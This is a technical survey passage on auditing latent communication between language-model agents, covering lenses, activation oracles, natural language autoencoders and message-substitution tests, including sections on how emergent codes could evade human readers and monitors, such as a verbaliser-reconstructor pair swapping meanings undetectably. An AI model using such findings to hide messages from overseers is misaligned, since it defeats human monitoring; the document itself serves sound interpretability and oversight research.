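English words also appear in models' intermediate layers when they write in other languages. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) prompted four models to write sentences in several languages and checked whether the lens showed the English equivalent of each word. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before the French nouns. Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

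For Mandarin, 71% of words passed through English in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. These figures are easier to interpret than those for Dutch, because some Dutch words, such as "water", are spelled the same in English. Aya was trained on 23 languages and Gemma mainly on English, so the mix of languages in a model's training probably affects how much it relies on English.

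The lens alone cannot show that the models think in English, because it labels every state with an existing word, so even a language-neutral state might often get an English label. Schut and colleagues therefore ran a test that did not depend on the lens. They computed a direction for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language and added it to the model's states while it wrote in another. Directions computed from English generally worked better than directions computed from the language the model was writing in. If the states were fully language-neutral, the source language should have made little difference. But directions for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar, so the languages share much of their representation.

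Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoX*, replaced some words in multiple-choice questions with Morse code or emoji and put the code table in the prompt. At the last token of the prompt, they added up the lens probabilities of the decoded words and, separately, those of the answers. In three small models, the total for the decoded words peaked in an earlier layer than the total for the answers. This fits the model first decoding the words and then solving the question. The total for the answers also peaked a second time in the last layers, close to a peak for the decoded words. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model combines its results there.

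The order of the peaks is suggestive, but the measure counts any token that could begin a target word, such as "wa" for "water", so it can pick up unrelated words. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, answered only 26.6% of the four-option questions correctly when five words were encoded, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Its peaks therefore cannot be good evidence of successful decoding.

These results make it reasonable to try a lens on agents' shorthand, but each code has to be tested to see whether it is re-encoded English.

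### When lenses disagree

A reading may fail because of the lens used. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two lenses on Huginn, a model that passes its hidden states repeatedly through the same four blocks of computation before producing a token. Two final blocks, called the coda, then prepare the output. The logit lens applies the output layer directly to a hidden state, while the "coda lens" passes the state through the coda first. The questions were short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, and the table shows examples of the top five tokens under each lens for the same states.

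| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated block | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth repeated block | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The coda lens shows numbers in the fourth block, probably because training fitted the coda to that block's output. An analyst using only the logit lens might conclude that the block contains nothing about arithmetic. However, the coda also does its own computation, and some of what its lens shows may come from that computation. Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts need to judge a lens separately for each layer. Using the most readable block for each lens, they found little evidence that the intermediate result of a sum appeared before the final one.

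Two other lenses are meant to correct for differences between layers. The tuned lens uses a linear map and an offset for each layer, trained so that the reading matches the model's final prediction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites evidence that when the model has to pass through an unstated intermediate step, this lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step. An analyst decoding a message may want the intermediate step.

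The Jacobian lens instead estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts and positions. This gives a matrix *J* for each layer, and the lens becomes

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)).

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which *J* leaves the state unchanged. If the later layers swapped the two entries of the example state, turning (2, 1) into (1, 2), the Jacobian lens would return "circle", while the logit lens would still return "red".

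*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lens can show where information is easiest to decode. Two language models reasoned about their next move through a grid of walls and open cells. The researchers collected several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left" and its translations, and added up the probabilities the lens gave them at each position. The logarithm of this sum is the "loudness" of the direction signal. They then trained probes to predict, at each position, the move the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning there.

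For GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions was right 75% of the time at the positions the Jacobian lens rated loudest, 70% at those the logit lens rated loudest, and 66% at random positions. Chance accuracy was 25%. Accuracy still rose with Jacobian-lens loudness after Dimofte and colleagues removed the direction words and their neighbours, so the effect was not limited to places where the model wrote "left" or "right".

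The lens barely predicted which direction the model would choose. At the layer with the strongest reading, its most probable direction word matched the model's choice only 27% of the time. A high reading for a group of words therefore shows where to apply a probe, but the top word may be wrong. The evidence comes from one environment and two models, and the method requires the analyst to name the signal in advance.

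### Models trained to describe hidden states

Some newer methods produce sentences instead of a list of tokens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states (activations). According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert the states at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and train the oracle on tasks with known answers, such as classifying a text or predicting the words around a recorded state. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle trained this way was tested on three tasks that were not part of its training. It scored 92.5% on identifying languages, 85.3% on news topics and 84.1% on singular and plural, compared with 50% by chance.

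An oracle's answers are harder to trust when no one knows the correct answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's written confidence does not reflect the uncertainty in the hidden states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept may be present even if the oracle does not mention it. The question can also suggest an answer, which is a serious problem when the code is unknown.

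Natural language autoencoders avoid the question. One model, the verbaliser, describes a hidden state in English, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *m*|²),

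where *ĥ* is the rebuilt state and *m* is the average state. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not measure whether the descriptions are true. The verbaliser and the reconstructor are a sender and a receiver rewarded for successful reconstruction, so they could develop an emergent code of their own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that reconstruction cannot rule this out. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "red" and "blue" in every description and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the state. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a human reader mistakes red for blue and blue for red.

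Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar in early runs, where some descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. They prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. Paraphrasing the finished system's descriptions or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning. Many specific claims in the descriptions were still false. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

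Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from such descriptions. A language model judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the others had one or two false details. Scores were the share of the possible improvement over a baseline with shuffled evidence. The judge scored 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. With autoencoder descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation a state came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They may therefore reveal the subject of an agent's message without showing which detail it conveys.

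*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period after the first part of training, even as reconstruction kept improving. A brief final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate. The descriptions could also reveal information that the original model did not report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a book's period, a blogger's age or an essayist's native language from descriptions of its own states than from the text.

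A word in a description is evidence only if it appears more often than it would for other inputs. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders to models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. That rate would be weak evidence for a word like "book", because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found "book" in 40% of descriptions for models with other secret words.

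### Categories that have no word

A token lens can return only tokens that the model already has, which limits its readings even for ordinary concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to infer "black hole" to answer a question about event horizons. The lens shows "black", which could equally be the start of "black coffee".

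Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, uses such clues to propose longer phrases and then scores each phrase against the hidden state. Across five models, it ranked the right concept among the top ten for 36.6% of questions when it started from the Jacobian lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, that figure was at least 80% in every model. The main difficulty was therefore proposing the right phrase, and there may be no short phrase for a category that agents have invented.

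Suppose the example state had a third entry, which the agents use for a category of their own, such as "objects my partner cannot reach". If the state is (2, 1, 5) and the three words have 0 in the third position, the lens still ranks them "red", "circle", "blue", because the third entry, though the largest, has no effect on the order. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than a state has dimensions, so some tokens will usually point partly in the new direction. The lens will return those, and they may look like a translation.

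An analyst can look for several signs that this has happened:

- **Weak matches.** Scaling both states to length 1 reduces the score for "red" from 0.89 for (2, 1) to 0.37 for (2, 1, 5). Low scores can also mean that the lens does not suit the layer, so the comparison should use plain-English messages at the same layer.
- **Information left over.** The analyst can subtract the part of the state that a few top words account for and train a probe on the rest. If the probe still distinguishes the agents' situations on new examples, the words have missed something. The number of words has to be small, because enough word directions can reproduce almost any state.
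- **Words that do not follow the code.** The receiver may respond differently to two messages that get the same words, or identically to messages that get different ones. The words then do not match the distinctions that matter to the receiver.
- **Failure on close alternatives.** If the words really translate a message, a reader who sees only them should be able to pick its true meaning from descriptions that differ in one detail, as in Denamganaï's test.

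An analyst can test these checks on a known code. For example, the analyst could teach a model one symbol for "red circles and blue squares", a category with no everyday name, and apply the lens to the model's states. If the lens returns only "red" and "circle" and the checks detect no problem, they would probably also miss a new category in an emergent code. This matters most for states unlike those of ordinary text, such as the vectors some models use for reasoning, which can lie far from any word's embedding.

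## Testing whether the receiving model uses what a hidden-state message contains

Probes and lenses can show what information a hidden-state message encodes, but an analyst has to change the message to find out whether the receiver uses that information. Several research groups did this with communicating language models in 2026, mostly by replacing the message with one the sender had produced for a different input. They found that a message can improve the receiver's answers even when it was produced for a different question.

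### How language models exchange hidden states

Current systems send embeddings, hidden states, or cached keys and values. At each step, a system called CIPHER sends the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the sender gives each token. If the sender gives "red" 60% and "blue" 40%, the message contains a weighted average of their embeddings instead of the word "red".

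*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, a system in which a planner sends hidden states to an actor. As the planner writes a plan, Interlat saves the last-layer state from which the planner predicts each token. A small network called the adapter converts these states, and the actor receives them between two marker tokens in its input. Training adjusts both the adapter and the actor, and part of the objective rewards the actor for making different predictions when the message belongs to a different task. In a later stage, Du and colleagues froze the actor and trained a planner to send much shorter messages. On simulated household tasks, the actor succeeded 68.1% of the time with messages of 128 vectors and 66.4% with messages of eight.

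*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, which involves no training. It runs a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver in sequence, and only the solver writes text. Each agent reads the question and its own instructions, then feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, typically 40 to 80 times. Before each step, the system multiplies this state by a matrix that approximately converts the model's output directions into its input embeddings. When the agent finishes, the system places a copy of its cached keys and values from every layer in front of the next agent's own cache.

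KVComm also relays caches, but only from selected layers. C2C uses a trained projector to convert one model's cache into a form that another model can take in.

| System | What it sends | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Averaged embeddings | Nothing |
| Interlat | Last-layer hidden states | Adapter and receiver, then the sender for short messages |
| LatentMAS | Caches from all layers | Nothing |
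| KVComm | Caches from some layers | Nothing, but sample data determine the layers |
| C2C | Converted caches | Projector |

An emergent code can develop only where training or interaction shapes the messages. The model in LatentMAS was never trained to communicate through the vectors it sends, so any structure in them comes from ordinary language-model training. Interlat's full-length messages are similar, since only the receiving side is trained. Its short messages are closer to an emergent code because the planner learns to send vectors that help the actor.

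Zou and colleagues prove that an agent given a relayed cache produces the same output as if it had processed the previous agent's output directly, so they call the transfer lossless. The proof establishes what reaches the receiver but doesn't show how the receiver uses it. They also report that LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate than a similar chain of agents communicating in text. But the two systems differ in how the agents reason as well as how they communicate, so the comparison cannot show that the content of the messages caused the gain.

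### Informative messages that the receiver ignores

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) introduced the distinction between positive signalling (informative messages) and positive listening (messages that affect the receiver) in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. By their definition, a receiver shows positive listening if even one message changes its behaviour compared with a message of all zeros.

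Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on games in which each agent chose one of two, four or eight actions. A new table of random payoffs determined the rewards in each round. Both agents saw the payoffs and exchanged symbols before acting. Each agent's symbols came to predict its own next action, as if it were announcing its plan.

Lowe and colleagues tested whether the receiving agent used the symbol it was sent. They held each game fixed, tried every possible symbol, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities depended on the symbol. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, this measure was within 2% of the value it takes when the symbol has no effect.

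Lowe and colleagues also trained agents while replacing each symbol with a random one before delivery. In the two-action games, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its action was 0.198 for these agents and 0.202 for normal ones, so the correlation did not depend on the symbols being useful. Each agent chose its action and its symbol from the same hidden layer, and training had separated the states in that layer by the action each required. Even an untrained symbol output tends to give different symbols for states that lie far apart. When they gave actions and symbols separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

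An analyst studying only the sender would have seen clear clusters in its hidden states and could have decoded its next action from its symbols. But the listener had little reason to use the symbols, because the payoffs alone predicted the sender's action about as well as the payoffs and symbol together.

Correlations between messages and actions can also fail to show that a receiver uses the messages. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver chooses the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to "I will take action 1" is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half. Pooled over all games, the symbols and the receiver's actions look unrelated, although the receiver uses every symbol. The test therefore has to change the message while holding the situation fixed.

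### Messages from a different question

Hidden-state messages are continuous, so an analyst cannot try them all. Zhang and Emu instead compared four conditions in their July 2026 audit of LatentMAS:

1. The receiver gets no message.
2. It gets an other-example message, which the sender produced for a different question.
3. It gets a self-generated message, which the receiver produced for the current question with the same amount of computation.
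4. It gets the current-example message, which the sender produced for the current question.

They defined five measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and a fact about the sender, here whether the sender's own answer is correct |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current-example message and with none |
| Causal influence of communication | Its predictions with the current-example and other-example messages |
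| Content-attributable gain | Its accuracy with the current-example and other-example messages |
| Self-substitution gap | Its accuracy with the current-example and self-generated messages |

The total effect of a message on accuracy then splits into two parts:

current − none = (other − none) + (current − other).

The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message of this kind about the wrong question. The second is the gain attributable to the message's content. The table gives the results in percentage points for grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge).

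| Benchmark and model | Total effect | Other-example effect | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

The channel hardly changed Qwen3-4B's total accuracy on GSM8K. But a message about the wrong question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content restored 5.17 of those points. The 95% confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. For Qwen3-8B, both estimates have the opposite sign, but Zhang and Emu tested that model on only 60 questions and do not report that the intervals exclude zero.

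On MATH-500, more than half of Qwen3-4B's 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The other 6.67 points can be attributed to the message's content, with an interval of 0.42 to 12.50 points. This is weak evidence that the content helped, because the test was a single run on 60 problems and 6.67 points is only four of them. For Qwen3-8B, the interval for the gain from content includes zero.

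The self-substitution gap shows whether the receiver could have produced an equally useful message itself. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the gap was −2.00 points, with an interval that includes zero, so there is no evidence that a separate sender helped. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the gap was +10.00 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. This equals the total effect, so self-generated messages did no better than no message. However, messages about the wrong problem still produced a gain of 8.13 points. Most of the sender's apparent contribution therefore did not depend on its work on the given problem, and may have come from something all its messages share, such as its instructions.

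Zhang and Emu counted an effect as negligible only if its whole interval lay within one point of zero. None of the intervals for the content-attributable gain or the self-substitution gap met this standard. They also found that how much a message changed the receiver's first predicted token was a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy.

### When the receiver needs the message

A receiver that can solve a problem alone may not need even a clear message. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, therefore added a task in which only the sender had the necessary information. The sender read a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up signal word. The receiver saw one signal word and had to choose the name paired with it from the four.

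An August 2026 audit tested LatentMAS, KVComm and C2C with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. Each system answered 500 questions in each of three runs.

| System | Right cache | Another example's cache | Cache of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 6% |

With the right cache, LatentMAS conveyed the information perfectly. When the sender's list was irrelevant to the question, accuracy was about 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With another example's cache, accuracy fell to 11% because the receiver followed the wrong list. About 64% of its answers were correct for the example that the cache came from, compared with 21–23% when the sender's list was irrelevant. Four other models from three families gave similar results with the right cache, although one reached only about 85%.

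C2C shows why a comparison with zeros is not enough. The right cache beat zeros by 17 points, but a cache from another example worked just as well, so the gain is not evidence that C2C conveyed the sender's information. C2C's published evaluation hardly covers this pair of models, so the result may not apply to other pairs. Cheng and colleagues got the same result when they put the information in short paragraphs instead of lists.

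The perfect score for LatentMAS does not show that its fed-back hidden states carried the facts, because the relayed cache also includes the vectors that the sender stored while reading the list. Cheng and colleagues also tested a version that kept only the newest fed-back positions. Accuracy was about 3.5% with either the right or the wrong cache, but only about 19% of the answers were in a readable format, so this change may have broken the receiver in other ways. A geometric analysis of a relayed cache should still separate the fed-back positions from those stored during reading, because the sender's stored reading of the question could otherwise be mistaken for a code.

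On ordinary benchmarks, the content of the message made almost no difference to accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K whether it received the caches for the right question or for a different one. Across seven combinations of benchmark and Qwen3 model, Cheng and colleagues established that the difference was smaller than 2.8 points, a limit they took from the gain that Zou and colleagues claim over communication in text. The only difference they detected was 1.52 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Zhang and Emu estimated 5.17 points for the same model and benchmark. Both differences are in the same direction, but the smaller estimate is probably more reliable because Cheng and colleagues used five runs of 500 questions, while Zhang and Emu used three runs of 100.

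A message can raise a model's accuracy substantially without conveying anything about the question. On medical exam questions, Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% with no cache, 74.8% with another question's cache and 75.2% with the right one. The wrong cache therefore produced 10.6 points of the 11-point gain. Much of the gain probably came from better formatting, since the scoring program failed to read 554 of the 2,500 answers given without a cache, but only 34 of those given with the right one. Among the answers it could read, 82% were correct without a cache and 76% with the right one. The unreadable answers may have come from harder questions, but these figures are not evidence that the cache improved the model's medical reasoning.

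### A channel trained to convey facts

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a receiver follows the content of learned vectors. Diffusion language models start from a masked text and revise it over many passes. During this process, a sender passed the receiver four vectors of 128 numbers each. Training adjusted only the networks that wrote and read the messages, not the language models themselves.

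| Task | No message | Right message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookup facts, split between agents | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| One agent knows which slot to look up, the other has the table | 9.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Science questions with one key fact per agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

Each pair of lookup questions gave the receiver the same information but the sender different facts. When Gazzaev and colleagues replaced the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer 89.4% of the time and gave the answer that the new fact implied 72.9% of the time. In the table task, the receiver's answer followed the substituted fact every time. These results are stronger evidence that the receiver uses the message's content than a fall in accuracy would be, because a damaged message could also cause errors but would not produce a particular new answer.

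On the science questions, the score was 34.0 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one (95% confidence interval 30.7 to 37.2). Of that difference, 8.2 points came from the right message raising the score above its level with no message, and 25.8 came from the wrong message lowering it.

Gazzaev and colleagues stress that they trained the channel under supervision and that their results do not establish an emergent language. For the science questions, training encouraged each message to preserve the label of the correct answer, so a probe that recovered the label would be finding something the researchers had put there. Each substituted message came from a question with a different correct label, so nearly all of the harm from substitution could come from the receiver following a wrong label. The experiment shows that the receiver used the messages, but not that they conveyed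 the scientific facts.

An analyst also needs to test each exchange separately. In the table task, the first message specifies which slot to look up, and the reply contains the code. Allowing only one late exchange reduced accuracy from 100% to 10.8%. On the science questions, however, one late message worked better than four rounds of exchange (87.8% compared with 80.8%).

### Swapping along a proposed direction

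Replacing a whole message can show that the receiver uses its content, but not which part of the content matters. To test a claim that one direction carries colour, the analyst needs to change the message along that direction only. If *m* is the current message, *o* is a real message about an object of another colour, and *v* is the proposed direction with length 1, then the edited message is

*m*′ = *m* + ((*o* − *m*) · *v*) *v*.

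The edited message has the same component along *v* as *o* and otherwise matches *m*. If *v* carries only colour, the receiver should choose an object with the colour from *o* and the shape from *m*. The analyst should write down this prediction before running the test.

A direction from which a linear probe can read a property may still fail this test. In the earlier four-object code, the vectors were (1, 1) for the red circle, (−1, −1) for the red square, (1, −1) for the blue circle and (−1, 1) for the blue square. A linear probe can read shape from the first entry, but changing that entry of the red circle from 1 to −1 gives (−1, 1), the blue square, so the edit changes colour as well as shape. To change shape alone, the analyst has to reverse the signs of both entries. An analyst who recorded only whether the receiver chose a square would miss the change in colour.

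The reverse edit keeps the component of *m* along *v* and takes everything else from *o*, so the receiver should choose the colour from *m* and the shape from *o*. If it chooses the colour from *o* instead, the message also carries colour outside *v*, and the receiver depends on that copy.

*What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) shows how to test a precise claim about meaning. Four copies of a small language model worked through calculations modulo 17, in which numbers wrap around after 16. The first copy read the starting value, and each later copy applied an operation to the previous result. The messages they passed on were pairs of vectors, each containing 896 numbers. Marincat compared ten systems where each copy could see only its own part of the problem with ten where every copy could see the whole problem.

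The proposed meaning of a message was the current result of the calculation. Suppose one calculation doubles 5 and adds 3, while another adds 4 to 9. Both give 13, so swapping their messages should not change the answer. If the next operation multiplies by 3, the answer is 39, or 5 modulo 17. Swapping in a message for 7 should instead produce 21, or 4 modulo 17.

In six systems whose copies had restricted views of the problem, 94–100% of answers stayed the same when a message was swapped for another with the same value, and swapping in messages for other values moved the answers towards the predicted ones. One system in which every copy could see the whole problem also performed well and needed its messages, but its messages for the same value were not interchangeable. A probe might have decoded the value from those messages too, but the receiver's answers must have depended on more than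 the value.

Marincat chose the six systems after seeing the results and tested the swaps only on questions those systems had answered correctly. The first half of training also included a classifier on the messages, which may have made the code represent the value more clearly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method than for how often such codes arise.

Zhang and Emu describe a way to measure how much each part of a message matters. The analyst starts with an other-example message, restores one part of the current-example message, and computes

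restored share = (*L*(restored) − *L*(other)) / (*L*(current) − *L*(other)),

where *L* measures how strongly the receiver favours the correct answer. A share near 1 means that restoring this part recovers nearly the whole effect, and a share near 0 means that it recovers almost nothing. The part could be a layer, a group of positions or, for a geometric claim, a subspace. The share is meaningful only if the two complete messages have clearly different effects.

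A swap with no effect is hard to interpret if the receiver can get the information elsewhere. When Cheng and colleagues also gave the receiver the sender's list as text, it answered every question correctly whether it had the right cache or the wrong one. A test of a colour direction should therefore use situations where the receiver cannot see the colour directly.

### Replacements unlike any real message

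Neural networks can fail on an input because it is unusual, whether or not it lacks information they need. Lowe and colleagues warned in 2019 that setting messages to zero could harm agents even if the messages contained nothing useful. On the medical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 60.5% with a cache of zeros, 3.7 points lower than with no cache. With caches of random numbers, it got none of the 2,500 questions right, even though Cheng and colleagues had matched the numbers' mean and variance to those of the real caches.

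Du and colleagues tested Interlat with several kinds of replacement. The table gives success rates on household tasks of the kind used in training.

| Message | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Right message | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| None | 62.1% | 50.5% |
| From a different task | 61.4% | 53.6% |
| Right message, randomly rotated | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Noise with the same mean and covariance | 65.7% | 44.5% |

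Du and colleagues conclude that the actor depends on meaningful geometry in the messages, but the results with synthetic replacements do not consistently support this. Rotating the messages lowered the larger model's score by 12.6 points and the smaller one's by only 2.1. The larger model did better with noise than with no message, while the smaller one did worse. Real messages from a different task gave more consistent results, close to those without a message. This comparison also needs careful interpretation, because Interlat's training explicitly rewarded the actor for distinguishing right messages from wrong ones.

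Inserting vectors can harm a model's performance regardless of what they contain. Cheng and colleagues had Qwen3-8B draft answers to 200 questions and Qwen3-4B decide whether to keep or replace each answer. They then placed 16 vectors in front of the smaller model's input to convey information from the larger model. The table gives the net number of answers that the smaller model corrected.

| What the smaller model received | Net corrections |
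|---|---|
| Nothing extra | +1 |
| The information as text | −4 |
| The right vectors | −36 |
| Shuffled vectors | −46 |
| Random token embeddings | −46 |

All three kinds of vector lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The model often failed to state a decision at all, which counted as an error. With random embeddings, this happened on about 51 of the 200 questions, enough to account for the whole drop. If the researchers had compared the right vectors only with no vectors, they might have concluded that the model had read the message and been misled by it.

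An edit along a single direction can also create a message that no sender would produce. Suppose a code places the months on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Replacing April's first entry with July's gives (−1, 1), which lies well outside the circle. If the receiver makes an error, the cause could be the vector's unusual length. Rotating the message around the circle would keep it realistic.

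The analyst can check for this problem by comparing the edited message's length and its distance from the nearest real message with those of unedited messages, and by confirming that the receiver still gives well-formed answers. Choosing *o* to differ from *m* only in the property being tested also helps, since this usually keeps the edit small. The analyst can also make edits of the same size along other directions in which real messages vary. If those edits change the receiver's choice of colour just as often, the swap is not evidence that *v* carries colour.

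## Separating structure the code created from structure that was there already

Swapping messages can show that a receiver uses a direction in them, but not where that direction came from. Language models arrange many concepts in an orderly way before they communicate with each other. If messages about the twelve months form a circle, the agents may have developed a cyclic code for dates, or the sender may be passing on the way it represents months in any text.

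Agents can build a code on representations they already have, so structure that was there before they communicated does not rule out an emergent code, but it is not evidence of one either. To show that communication created a structure, an analyst has to find a difference between the agents and a matched control, a model as similar as possible but without the communication.

### Circles and lines from word counts

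Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where some of this order comes from. They start with word embedding models, which learn a vector for each word using only how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words *i* and *j*, these models approximately fit the score

*M*(*i*, *j*) = log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))],

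where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the two words occur together, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are their individual probabilities. The score is positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors roughly equals their score.

Suppose each season scores 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite season. These vectors have exactly those dot products:

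| Season | Vector | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| winter | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| spring | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| summer | (1, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| autumn | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

The centred vectors lie at equal distances around a circle, although the model's only input was how often the words occur together. They do so because the scores depend only on how far apart two seasons are, a property called translation symmetry. Karkada and colleagues prove that when a cyclic list of words has this symmetry, the word vectors' coordinates are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves usually have the largest amplitude, so the first two principal components show a circle. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, and a linear probe can recover the approximate year from a few components.

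These predictions closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of a large language model. However, the proofs cover only word embeddings, and language models also adapt their hidden states to context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months' hidden states became more circular from layer to layer.

When Karkada and colleagues removed the Wikipedia data on how months occur together, the resulting vectors still placed the months around a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also follow the seasons, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order. An analyst therefore cannot rule out inherited structure by checking that the agents never saw the months listed in order while learning to communicate.

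*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry. For major and minor chords, it derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory, from the symmetries of transposition and inversion. The paper concludes that the geometry of learned representations often follows from symmetry in the data. If a navigation game treats all compass headings alike, an agent trained on it from scratch might arrange the headings in a circle whether or not it sends messages.

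A departure from the inherited arrangement is more informative. Suppose two language models schedule deliveries, and their reward depends only on naming the right quarter of the year. In the inherited circle, March is about as close to April as to February. Suppose that in the hidden states for their messages, March is much closer to February than to April, with similar gaps at the other quarter boundaries. If the same model shows no such gaps when it reads the dates alone, learning to communicate probably produced them.

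### What a single agent already represents

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, presented at ICML in 2026, examined a four-agent system that exchanged hidden states while working on maths, science and programming problems. Linear probes identified the type of task and each agent's role from these states almost perfectly. They could do so even if the agents had developed no code, because different types of task are worded differently and agents in such systems usually have instructions that state their role. The study also found that the states left most of the available dimensions unused and that different agents' states contained much of the same information.

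The hidden states also indicated whether an answer was correct, but probes found this information equally well in single agents working alone. The study therefore attributes it to the underlying model rather than to collaboration, such as one agent checking another's work. It also concludes that the apparent richness of the messages reflects the model's existing geometry.

The single-agent comparison shows that collaboration did not create the correctness signal. The messages might still convey it, and a receiver could use it to decide how much to trust the sender. Only a substitution test could show whether that happens.

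*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* tested the matrix that converts hidden states in LatentMAS. Replacing it with the identity matrix caused no significant loss of accuracy on three benchmarks. In programming, agents that shared hidden states did better than single agents, but they did even better with a random matrix that had the same spectrum as the original. The benefit therefore did not depend on the original matrix's particular directions.

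### What HyLaT's clusters need

In *HyLaT*, each agent sends six vectors and a short written answer. These messages cluster by subject in a plot where two principal components account for 70.5% of the variance. The paper concludes that the channel organises information around a few directions of meaning.

The few directions that hold most of the variance might only separate the five datasets. If two components hold 70.5% of the variance, the participation ratio, a measure of the effective number of dimensions, can be at most about 4. The averages of five datasets can differ in up to four dimensions, so these differences could account for most of the structure even if the vectors contained little information about any particular question.

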